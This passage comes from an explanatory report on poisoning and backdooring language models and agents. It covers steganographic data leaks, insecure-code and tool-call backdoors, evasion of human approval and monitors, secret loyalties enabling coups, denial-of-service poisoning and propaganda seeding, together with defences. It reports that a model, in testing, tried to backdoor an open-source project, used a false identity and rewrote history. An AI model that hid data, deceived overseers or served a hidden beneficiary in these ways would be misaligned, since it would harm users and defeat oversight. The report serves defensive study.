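In Haryati and Zychlinski's test, restricting lookups to approved names stopped the leak, and the refused lookups served as an alarm. Haryati and Zychlinski also recommend planting fake credentials that nobody has a reason to use, so that their appearance in the logs reveals a leak. Cutting off the network completely would be safer, but the agent could no longer install software, read online documentation or use web services. An approved list is a compromise, since data can still escape through any approved service where the attacker can read what the agent posts.

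#### Keeping secrets away from the model

A company can prevent a poisoned model from leaking credentials by keeping them where the model can't read them, in a separate program that adds them to each approved request after the model has written it. This takes extra engineering, and the program must restrict what the requests can do, since a poisoned agent could misuse the access without seeing the credentials.

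This approach works less well for documents, because an agent can't summarise a contract without reading it. Stored conversations are also at risk. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a poisoned agent that looks up a user's earlier conversations, supposedly to give a better answer, and sends out personal details in what looks like an ordinary search request. Giving an agent access only to the files and history that a task needs would limit the loss but make the agent less helpful.

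### Hiding data in ordinary text

A model with no tools can still leak data if the attacker can read what it writes, such as an email reply or a published report. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with about 8 billion parameters to take a secret from their context and encode it in the wording of ordinary answers. Someone who knew the code could recover the secret from the text alone.

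The channel carries little data. The secrets were 32 bits long, enough for four letters, and took up the first 32 tokens of an answer. At that rate, a 20-character password would need five such messages, and a 6,000-character document would need 1,500. Longer secrets were also less accurate. At 40 to 64 bits, between 80.4% and 88.5% of the bits were correct, compared with 50% for guessing, so a single answer would rarely contain the whole secret. Meier and colleagues trained the models only on 32-bit secrets and expect more varied training to help.

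Accuracy also depended on whether the model had seen the request in training. The Llama model transmitted 87.4% of new secrets perfectly when it had seen the request and 56.1% when it had not. For the Ministral model, the figures were 78.0% and 59.7%. Combining three answers raised Ministral's 78.0% to 97%, so an attacker who can collect several answers containing the same secret is more likely to recover it. Surrounding the secret with a lot of other text reduced the share of correct bits from 96% to 71%, which suggests that a secret in a long document would be harder to steal.

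*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this channel matters even where a company inspects every tool call, because people routinely send reports and messages outside the company. It also describes the altered text as hard for human readers to recognise, but its experiment only weakly supports this. When three annotators judged answers one at a time, their majority verdict was right about 80% of the time. When they could see a normal answer alongside, it was right in 86% to 91% of cases. Odd spelling and capitalisation often gave the altered text away. However, the annotators knew that some answers contained hidden data, which an ordinary reader wouldn't be looking for.

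#### Rewriting the answers

Paraphrasing an answer with another, trusted model destroys the hidden data because the code depends on the exact words. The paraphrase has to be thorough, because Meier and colleagues found that the models repeated the secret throughout the answer, so an attacker could often recover it from any long enough passage left unchanged. Paraphrasing also makes every answer slower and more expensive, and it works poorly for computer code, quotations and legal text, where the exact wording matters. The researchers warn that future attackers might develop codes that survive paraphrasing.

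Clean fine-tuning also worked, although it had failed against the tool-call backdoor. After about 1,500 clean examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and the attacker recovered no secret intact. After 7,000, the attacker did no better than guessing. A customer who fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own purposes may therefore remove this kind of backdoor without knowing it was there, but a customer who uses the model as delivered doesn't get this protection.

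## Turning a model's judgements and actions to the attacker's advantage

A poisoned model can benefit an attacker without leaking any data, by making decisions in the attacker's favour or acting on the attacker's behalf while working normally for everyone else. The planted behaviour can be as narrow as giving one wrong label or as broad as consistently serving one person's interests.

### Classifiers that let chosen inputs through

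Companies use models to screen payments for fraud, files for malware and messages for abuse. A backdoor in such a model benefits anyone who wants a particular input to pass. The attacker usually submits that input, so they can include the trigger, and the backdoor may have to work only a few times. To plant it, they need control over some of the labels in the training data, which dataset suppliers and employees who label cases have. The security classifier that Karlsen and Eilertsen poisoned dismissed every malicious alert about one chosen user.

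Even if a company hasn't found the trigger, it can limit the loss by having people check a random sample of approved cases. Suppose a bank's staff check 1% of approved payments and always recognise fraud. An attacker who gets 50 fraudulent payments past the model then has a 39% chance of being caught, rising to 95% with 300 payments. A single large payment would usually get through, so the bank should check large payments more often.

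### Assistants that favour a product or a viewpoint

A seller gains if a poisoned assistant recommends its product more often, and a government gains if the assistant presents its position more favourably. This kind of poisoning doesn't need a trigger. Researchers have planted such preferences through web text and through a supplied dataset. Lai and colleagues planted a preference for a brand of 3D printer through a server that the model consulted during training.

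Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying form of subversion, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. That is probably true only of large biases. Suppose an assistant recommends a brand in 20% of its answers about a kind of product, and poisoning raises this to 22%. Testers would need about 6,500 such answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the assistant gives a million such answers a month, the seller gains 20,000 recommendations. Customers rarely have an unpoisoned version for comparison, and nobody can say how often an unbiased assistant should recommend a brand.

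### Coding models that write insecure code

Insecure code benefits an attacker who can later break into the software. The attacker doesn't have to contact the model again, because the flaw stays in the program even after the company stops using the model.

An outsider may be able to plant this kind of backdoor by publishing code. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes TrojanPuzzle, an attack that places examples in public repositories so that a coding model recommends vulnerable code for certain programming tasks. A model supplier can plant a backdoor more easily. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE, describes backdoors in models that repair code. The trigger was the codebase a file came from, so a team that tried such a model on other code would have seen ordinary repairs.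 One person made the models, training each on a single graphics processor for between 14 minutes and a few hours.

Cleaning up afterwards could be the hardest part. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding agent that writes much of America's new software for nine months before its developer discovers the backdoor. The agent's code has flaws no more often than other AI-written code, so nobody can tell which code is sabotaged, and companies have to rewrite years of infrastructure. Rewriting that much seems too pessimistic, since companies could scan the code with other models and start with the most exposed systems. But they would need to know which code the agent had written, so they should record which model produced each change.

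#### The pattern in DeepSeek-R1

A widely used model has shown behaviour that resembles an insecure-code backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters from a Chinese developer. The security company ran the model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer or setting and collected five answers for each combination. Another model scored the security of the code, and was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a human reviewer on 85 answers.

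DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of answers to prompts without any of these descriptions. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a detailed answer in its reasoning.

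The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because each description produced only 250 answers. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, the gap of 8.2 percentage points is little more than two standard errors, and chance would probably produce a few gaps of that size among 120 comparisons. Similar results for other sensitive terms make chance a less likely explanation of the whole pattern, although CrowdStrike doesn't describe correcting for the number of comparisons.

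#### Why the pattern does not prove intent

CrowdStrike does not have enough information to establish the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that association may have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment.

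A backdoor and an accident of this kind can look identical from outside, because in both cases the model behaves worse when a condition holds. How much the pattern should change an investigator's mind depends on how often each cause would produce it:

odds of sabotage afterwards = odds beforehand × Pr[pattern | sabotage] / Pr[pattern | accident].

Suppose the investigator first puts the odds of sabotage at 1 to 100. If sabotage is twice as likely as an accident to produce the pattern, the odds rise only to 1 to 50.

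An effect as small as one extra vulnerable answer in 12 might suggest an accident, since a saboteur would presumably want more, though one who wanted to escape notice might settle for that. The kind of flaw is more informative than the size of the effect. In one example, the model's answer for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid code, and a program that doesn't run is of little use to an intruder. Stronger evidence of sabotage would be a repeated flaw that a particular attacker could exploit, or training examples that paired these groups with insecure code, together with a record of who added them.

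The flaws are dangerous for a Tibetan organisation, whatever caused them. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough.

### Agents that run an attacker's commands

A poisoned agent can give the attacker whatever access its user has given it. Hu and colleagues showed that an outsider could plant a backdoor in an agent through pretraining data. In November 2026, Microsoft published two warnings about attackers with more access. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) describes how researchers tampered with a capable agent's weights, editing fewer than ten neurons to turn it into a sleeper agent. They also found that frontier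 agents could detect such edits. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not yet seen the technique in real attacks.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, measured what a poisoned checkpoint can do. It assumed that the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it. The researchers poisoned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which people can run on their own computers. When an agent running one of these models came across the trigger in a file or file name during a harmless task, such as summarising a repository, it made a tool call that deleted the user's working files, leaked the commands run on the computer or gave the attacker remote access.

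The researchers tested the agents on held-out tasks like those in training, and on tasks in five unfamiliar public repositories. The table gives the range across both models and all payloads tested.

| Poisoned examples, relative to clean ones | Success on familiar tasks | Success in unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (command-leaking payload only) | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
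| 25% | 85.9–100% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50% | 85.9–100% | 84.1–94.8% |

After more training, the highest rate rose to 96.2%. These rates count only runs in which the agent encountered the trigger. In the test that averaged 94.8%, the agent never encountered the trigger in 10 of the 100 runs, and the payload succeeded in 85.

A publisher can easily use this much poison, unlike someone who slips a few examples into a developer's dataset. But the attack may not require a large share. Syros and colleagues always used about 2,400 clean examples, so 10% was only about 240 poisoned ones. In *SilentCall*, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, which had to be at least 750. An attacker might succeed with a smaller share of a larger dataset.

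#### What a customer might notice

Poisoning made both models worse at ordinary tasks, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning to repair the damage. The table shows average scores on two sets of programming and computer tasks.

| Model and test | Clean model | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
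| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The attack success rate barely changed during the repair. Syros and colleagues conclude that the models recovered most or all of their lost performance. This fits the smaller model, but it fits the larger one only if tasks that timed out are excluded, and a customer would count them. The smaller model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite also doesn't show that poisoned models generally outperform clean ones, because the clean model didn't receive the extra training.

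The backdoor's success depended partly on the software that ran the model as an agent. Syros and colleagues created the poisoned examples with Anthropic's Claude Code, where the payload succeeded in 97% of runs with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. Without adaptation, it also succeeded in 74% and 77% of runs in a program called Pi, and in 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. In another experiment, they tied the backdoor to Claude Code, and the trigger never activated it in Pi. A company that tests a model in one program and uses it in another could therefore miss the backdoor.

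An operator might catch these models by reading their reasoning, because they mentioned the trigger before acting. Models trained without such reasoning carried out the payload in at most 1% of runs in unfamiliar repositories. But other researchers have built poisoned models whose reasoning looks harmless, so a more careful attack may not show this sign.

### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model would look for ways to help its beneficiary, even in situations the attacker had not foreseen. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such loyalties could help a small group, or even one person, seize power. A coup has traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems do their work, the plotters need fewer people to cooperate. The head of an AI project could make its systems secretly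 loyal, and an army or government might then adopt them because they had passed security tests.

#### Are models capable enough?

Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but might soon develop them. At least some of the necessary skills already exist. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours on the attempt. When someone challenged it, it used a false identity to vouch for itself and rewrote the project's change history.

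A model can therefore keep up a deceptive project for more than a day, but a coup would require much more. Over months of unrelated work, the model would have to recognise which actions helped its beneficiary and when it was safe to take them, and its copies would have to act together without a visible signal. It would also need control over weapons, money or communications. How much control it gets depends on institutions' choices as well as on technical progress.

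#### Could the loyalty stay hidden?

In Lamerton and Roger's short audits, auditors found a planted loyalty only when they already knew the beneficiary. But that loyalty was narrow, appearing in one kind of conversation. A loyalty broad enough for a coup would influence many decisions, giving auditors more chances to notice it.

Wide use also makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing its loyalty in each conversation, and has a million conversations a day, there is a 63% chance each day that it will do so at least once. Someone would still have to recognise what the model had revealed, and people are used to models giving strange answers. A loyalty would probably stay hidden longer in a military system that few people can query.

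#### Objections

One objection is that several companies develop advanced AI, so a loyalty planted in one company's model would not give the attacker control of the others. A government could buy from more than one supplier and use the systems to check each other. This protection weakens if most institutions depend on the same few models, or if suppliers train their models on each other's output. Draganov and colleagues used innocent-looking data to transfer a liking for a politician between different companies' models, although naming a favourite politician when asked is very far from helping that politician take power.

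Plotters may also have simpler options. The head of an AI project could restrict the best models to a small group, or openly order the models to obey. Hiding a model's loyalty is worth the trouble only where others would refuse to use a system they knew to be loyal to someone else, as armies, courts and rival companies generally would.

The plotters would also have to trust a plan they could not rehearse. They could test the model in simulations, but it might behave differently in a real crisis, or its developer might retrain or replace it before the coup. These difficulties make a coup less likely to succeed, though overconfident plotters might try anyway.

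Nobody has demonstrated a model whose loyalty to an attacker is both broad enough to help with a coup and hidden well enough to survive a determined audit. The premises of the coup scenario are more plausible as a forecast than as a description of current systems. The strongest reason to act early is that governments can still require audits and multiple suppliers before adopting a model, which would be much harder once they depended on one system.

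### Limiting the damage without finding the poison

A model's output does nothing until other software or a person acts on it. Let A be the set of actions that the surrounding system allows, and L(a) the loss that an action a would cause. However well the attacker has poisoned the model, the loss from any single action is at most

max L(a), over all a in A.

A company can remove a model's ability to take dangerous actions without knowing whether the model is poisoned or what triggers it. Many coding agents have far more access than they need. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that these agents inherit the developer's privileges and can act with little or no human review.

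Running the agent in isolation would have contained all three payloads in Syros and colleagues' study. If an agent works on a copy of the code in a disposable environment, it can delete only the copy. Software that leaks commands would capture only those run inside the environment, and would be deleted with it. If the environment accepts no outside connections, the attacker can't use it for remote access. The researchers recommend sandboxes and minimal access to tools, but they didn't test these defences.

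#### Where permissions and isolation fail

These limits can't block harmful actions that look like the model's normal work. A coding agent has to write code, so it can write insecure code, which does its damage after staff move it from the sandbox to the finished product. A model that approves payments can approve the wrong one. An attacker can also exploit access that the work requires. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* describes hidden instructions that made agents misuse a developer's legitimate permissions. That attack didn't involve poisoning, but a backdoor could use the same permissions.

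The software that enforces a limit can also have faults. Trent reports that four major coding agents had a flaw, disclosed in September 2026. They were supposed to install only reviewed versions of plugins but never checked that the code they received matched the reviewed version.

#### Where human approval fails

Approval helps only if people see what the agent is about to do. In *SilentCall*, poisoned agents stole the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, usually alongside the tool call the user had requested. At the standard setting, their replies never mentioned the theft, so a person who read only those replies would not notice it. The original model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned the call in more than 90% of replies.

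Reading 300 calls at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes of tedious work, and *SilentCall* describes how users switch to automatic approval after a run of correct results. It is more realistic to require approval only for rare and serious actions, such as sending money, releasing software or contacting a new server. Reviewers will still miss some malicious requests. If they catch half, a payload that has to act ten times will almost certainly be caught, but one that deletes everything at the first attempt has an even chance of succeeding.

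Automatic screening can reduce the number of calls people have to read. The monitor in *SilentCall* uses a small classifier to check each call and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But every malicious call carried the same payload, so this result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks.

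Divided authority would also restrict a secretly loyal model, because the model can't use powers it doesn't have. An institution could require models from different developers to agree on a serious decision, and a person to confirm it. Dividing authority works less well when the model only gives advice, because an official who trusts the advice will carry out the harmful action with their own authority. All these limits also slow the work, so an organisation will be tempted to relax them if its rivals give their agents more freedom.

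## Degrading or disrupting a model's outputs

Some attackers don't need a model to do anything for them. They only want it to be worse, slower or less trusted, and there are several ways to bring that about:

- General degradation lowers the quality of all the model's answers.
- Failure on a chosen subject spoils only the answers on that subject.
- Denial of service ties up the computers that run the model, often through endless answers, so users wait longer and the operator pays more.
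- Planted falsehoods make the model repeat particular untrue claims, and users who notice may stop trusting its other answers.

A competitor, a protester or an angry employee could have reason to do any of this. ByteDance accused an intern of disrupting its model training in 2024. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to spend much on sabotaging AI models at current capability levels. They expect this to change if weapons and weapons development come to depend on AI, and cite Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, as a precedent.

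### The trade-off between damage and concealment

Developers constantly measure accuracy, so they would soon notice a model that had become worse at everything. A loss confined to one subject is much harder to see, because

change in total score = share of the test on that subject × change on that subject.

If a subject makes up 1% of a test and the model's accuracy on it falls by 30 points, its overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, a gap that small could easily be chance, as with the backdoored shop assistant.

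Suppose a clean model scores 80% on every subject. The table shows how many questions testers would have to ask each version, clean and poisoned, to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level. They would need somewhat fewer if both versions answered the same questions.

| Loss of accuracy | Change in total score | Questions needed, judging by the total | Questions needed, all on the damaged subject |
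|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points on everything | −30 points | 36 | 36 |
| 30 points on 1% of questions | −0.3 points | 280,000 | 36 |
| 5 points on 1% of questions | −0.05 points | 10 million | 1,100 |

Testers who suspect the right subject can therefore find a large loss in minutes. Breaking down an existing test by subject is less useful, because a subject that makes up 1% of a 1,000-question test has only 10 questions, and a fall from 8 correct answers to 5 could easily be chance. Unpoisoned models also do better in some subjects than in others, so a customer may mistake a score of 50% on maritime law for an ordinary weakness. General benchmarks also missed the vaccine misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted.

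To stay hidden, an attacker has to spoil fewer answers. If an assistant answers a million questions a day, a 30-point drop in accuracy across all of them spoils 300,000 answers daily, while the same drop on 1% of questions spoils 3,000. The narrow attack would take 100 days to do as much harm as the general one does in a day, but it may well last that long. An attacker who wants to hurt one organisation gives up even less by being selective. Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that works normally until it detects a certain marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage the target, a fault that no measure of average accuracy would reveal.

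### Endless and costly answers

A language model stops writing when it produces a special token that ends the answer. The time and energy it uses grow roughly with the length of the answer, so an attacker can increase both by preventing the model from stopping. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists the usual consequences of denial of service as higher operating costs, slower responses and wasted processor time.

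Simply asking a model for a very long answer usually doesn't produce one. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave seven unpoisoned models such instructions, and the models either refused or wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens on average. The researchers think this is because a model rarely writes more than the longest answers in its fine-tuning data.

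The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service on ten examples, one of which had an extremely long answer. This cost less than a dollar. On 100 test requests for repetitive text, GPT-4o's average answer grew from 489 tokens to 16,384, the maximum the service allowed, and GPT-4o mini's grew from 584 to the same maximum. The quality and length of answers to ordinary requests hardly changed.

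The one poisoned example made up a tenth of the data, so this result doesn't show that one would be enough among thousands. Someone also has to send the requests, which openly ask for repetition, so limiting each user's consumption would contain much of the damage.

A model supplier can use a trigger instead. Gao and colleagues poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data for four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Unpoisoned models answered the triggered prompts in about 90 to 150 tokens. When the attacker also controlled the training procedure, the poisoned models wrote between 13,700 and 16,384 tokens on average. Among attacks that changed only the data, the more effective ones produced 3,000 to 9,700 tokens. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned models scored within 0.2 points of the clean models on a ten-point scale.

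How much this costs an operator depends on how often the trigger appears. If a normal answer takes 500 tokens and a triggered one 16,384, and a share q of requests contains the trigger, the average answer takes

500 + 15,884 · q tokens.

Triggering 1% of requests would increase the total by about a third, and triggering about 3% would double it. On a service with a million requests a day, doubling the total would take more than 30,000 triggered requests, which an attacker would struggle to send unnoticed. A small company gets fewer requests, so the attacker would need to send fewer. If the trigger is a phrase that customers already use, the attacker wouldn't need to send any.

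Gao and colleagues also made agents get stuck. With 1% of the data poisoned, coding agents responded to every triggered task with a program that never finishes. With 20% poisoned, agents that operate a computer stalled in 90% to 100% of triggered tasks, and shopping agents in 97% to 100%. The shopping agents kept trying to buy a product whose purchase button didn't work. An attacker would have to place that product in the shop beforehand. None of the agents got stuck on ordinary tasks.

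Operators can limit these losses without finding the poison by capping the length of answers, the running time of programs and the number of times an agent may repeat an action. If a customer support assistant usually writes 500 tokens per answer, a cap of 1,000 means that poison can at most double the usual length. Coding agents and models that reason at length need much higher caps, so an attacker can waste more computation before reaching them. Even so, Banerjee and Aarne consider availability well protected compared with integrity, because outages cost companies money straight away. Poison that made every answer 10% longer might be mistaken for ordinary wordiness, but it would add only about 10% to the bill.

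### The Pravda network

The best-known accusation of poisoning to spread falsehoods concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Russian articles in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year, but one of the English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The non-profit suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems and called this "LLM grooming".

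#### What NewsGuard measured

In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether the tactic was working. Analysts prompted ten chatbots with 15 false claims that the network had spread, phrasing each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request intended to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% rebutted it and 18.2% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

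The 33% figure, which news reports often quoted, is a poor estimate of what ordinary users see, because only a third of the prompts were neutral and NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for them. NewsGuard also counted answers as misinformation if they repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious. The figure doesn't isolate the network's influence either, because the same claims were available from the sources that the network copied, and the audit included no comparison with false claims that the network hadn't spread.

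#### Gaps in the available information

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. In April 2025, they ran 13 prompts several times each on four chatbots, from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to the Pravda network, usually while casting doubt on the claim. All 34 answers that linked to the network came from prompts about obscure details, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. They therefore blame data voids, which are topics that reputable sources barely cover, so a chatbot searching for them finds little except propaganda.

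The contrast is suggestive at best, because there were only three prompts about widely debunked claims. A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can invent an event that no reputable outlet will cover because it never happened. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void deliberately.

Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on questions that pro-Kremlin sites covered and mainstream media did not, and collected 128 answers on contested or false claims from each. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of these answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of the answers that repeated it included a caveat, but about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of all Mistral's presented the claim as true.

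Tests with broader samples of questions have had more reassuring results. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a study that put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a new test, done with help from NewsGuard's researchers, that used 30 questions about more recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", though some of the AI summaries above search results were less reliable.

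These results are compatible because the audits used different questions. A user who asks about an invented battle in a small village runs a high risk of getting propaganda, but few users ask such questions.

Data voids don't fully explain why AI search assistants cite hostile sources. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, where the assistants had other sources to choose from. Only 1% of them were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual. The paper mainly attributes the citations to how assistants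 select sources, since the rate did not rise before the election as it might have in a coordinated campaign.

Exaggerating the network's success can also help its owners. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns overstate their influence to justify their budgets, and that alarm about disinformation can make people distrust reliable sources.

#### Training data or live search

Whether any of this is model poisoning depends on how the claims reached the chatbots' answers. If a chatbot found them through a web search, its weights may be sound. In its report, NewsGuard doesn't clearly separate web search from training. It attributes the network's success largely to search engine optimisation, which raises pages in search results, but also describes how a flood of articles could corrupt training data.

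Most of the direct evidence points to search. A link to an article shows that the chatbot retrieved it. Timing also suggests search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, that is far too soon for the ranking to have come from training data. In the Global Disinformation Index's study, the models reported Russia's supposed capture of a village only weeks after state media announced it, and Claude's answer described the reports it had found.

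Some evidence supports the training route. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and reports further signs that models had absorbed them. But an article in the archive still has to pass a developer's filters and outweigh everything else in the training data on the subject. Openly published state media could have more influence this way, especially in languages with little text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in a large web dataset. Such text counts as poisoning only if someone published it to corrupt models.

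A tester could tell the routes apart by asking the same questions with web search turned off. If the model still makes a claim, it is probably in the weights; otherwise, it came from the search. An operator can block a website from search results immediately, but removing a claim from the weights may require retraining. Some developers take precautions against both routes. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the network's domains from its training data.

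Blocking sites has limits because the network keeps adding domains and other sites carry the same claims. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. About as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample was too small to rule out a benefit.

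### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, invites people to sabotage AI models. According to Futurism, it supplies links to corrupted data that website owners can hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. The data is thought to contain code with subtle logical errors. The organisers say they want to damage AI systems, which they regard as a threat to humanity. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, relays a report in The Register that five people are behind the project and that some of them work for major American AI companies. They are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check this.

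Poison Fountain's supporters cite the finding by Souly and colleagues that a small number of documents can poison a model, but that finding concerned backdoors with a trigger. The project aims to make models worse in general, so the amount of its faulty code relative to the correct code in the training data probably matters.

That would take a lot of data. When Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted false claims without a trigger, they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 11 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If only about 7% of pages survive filtering, as in Graf and colleagues' test, crawlers would have to collect roughly 150 million poisoned pages. An attack on coding ability alone might need fewer, because code is only part of the corpus, but nobody has shown what share would do noticeable harm.

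At least one programmer has responded to the call with *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software that puts hidden links to the corrupted material on every page. By default, it also tells crawlers not to collect that material, so only those that ignore the instruction will do so. This is evidence that the material is spreading, but there is no public evidence that it has made any model worse.

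A separate group of protesters on Reddit did get a visible result. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that their posts led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The error has since disappeared. It probably came from live search, since the posts described an event in June 2026 and the summary had repeated it by August.

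Large developers' filters make their models hard targets for this kind of protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that specialised models in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more exposed because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. If so, the protesters could do the most harm to organisations they did not intend to target.

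## What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

Poison Fountain works only if a developer trains on the data it publishes. An insider can poison a dataset, the training code or the finished weights directly, and can often see how the developer would check for poisoning. But the insider also takes a greater personal risk, because few people have this access and the developer knows who they are.

### What authorised access adds

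An insider with access to private post-training data avoids most of the uncertainty an outsider faces. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, only 5.5% of the poisoned web pages got past the filters, so an outsider who wanted 250 in the training set would need crawlers to collect about 4,550. An insider has to add only 250. Filtering is less likely to remove them because the data comes from an approved source. Fewer training stages follow, so later training also has fewer chances to weaken the poison's effect.

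An insider can also weaken the filter meant to remove poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks in which someone replaces a data filter with a worse one or sabotages its development. A small loss of accuracy is enough, because a filter that catches 99% of the poison lets through ten times as much as one that catches 99.9%. Developers can test for this by planting samples that the filter should catch. Out of 1,000 such samples, the 99.9% filter would miss one on average and the 99% filter would miss ten.

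An insider who controls the training code and reward settings can change how the program uses the data, or which answers it rewards, without altering the stored dataset. A reviewer who read every example would find nothing wrong. Engineers adjust these settings all the time, so one more change may attract little attention. An insider may also be able to switch off protections. In Lai and colleagues' attack, models learned to consult an attacker's server. Blocking outbound connections would have stopped this, but whoever runs the training cluster can allow those connections again.

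An insider who can change the weights directly can do so after the last stage of training, when no further training will weaken the backdoor. The insider can even do so after the last test, so customers use a different file from the one the testers examined. The theorems on undetectable backdoors mostly concern attackers with this kind of control.

Benchmarks and audits are less reliable when the attacker knows the tests. An outsider has to guess what testers will ask, but an insider may be able to read the questions and check that none of them activates the backdoor. An insider may also hear whom the auditors suspect, which matters because Lamerton and Roger's auditors found a secret loyalty only when they knew the beneficiary. Developers can keep some tests secret from the people who train the model, or have outside auditors do some of the testing.

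Finally, an insider may be able to delete logs and checkpoints, which makes it harder to tell sabotage from error afterwards. The insider may not need to delete anything if the developer routinely discards old checkpoints, or if colleagues accept that an odd result was a bug.

### Employees, intruders, contractors and agents

Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. They doubt that ordinary criminals will poison models, because stealing weights or demanding ransoms pays better. These are judgements, not based on measured frequencies. They expect the law to deter some insiders, but know of no case yet that has applied the main US computer fraud statute to an employee who corrupts a model through legitimate access.

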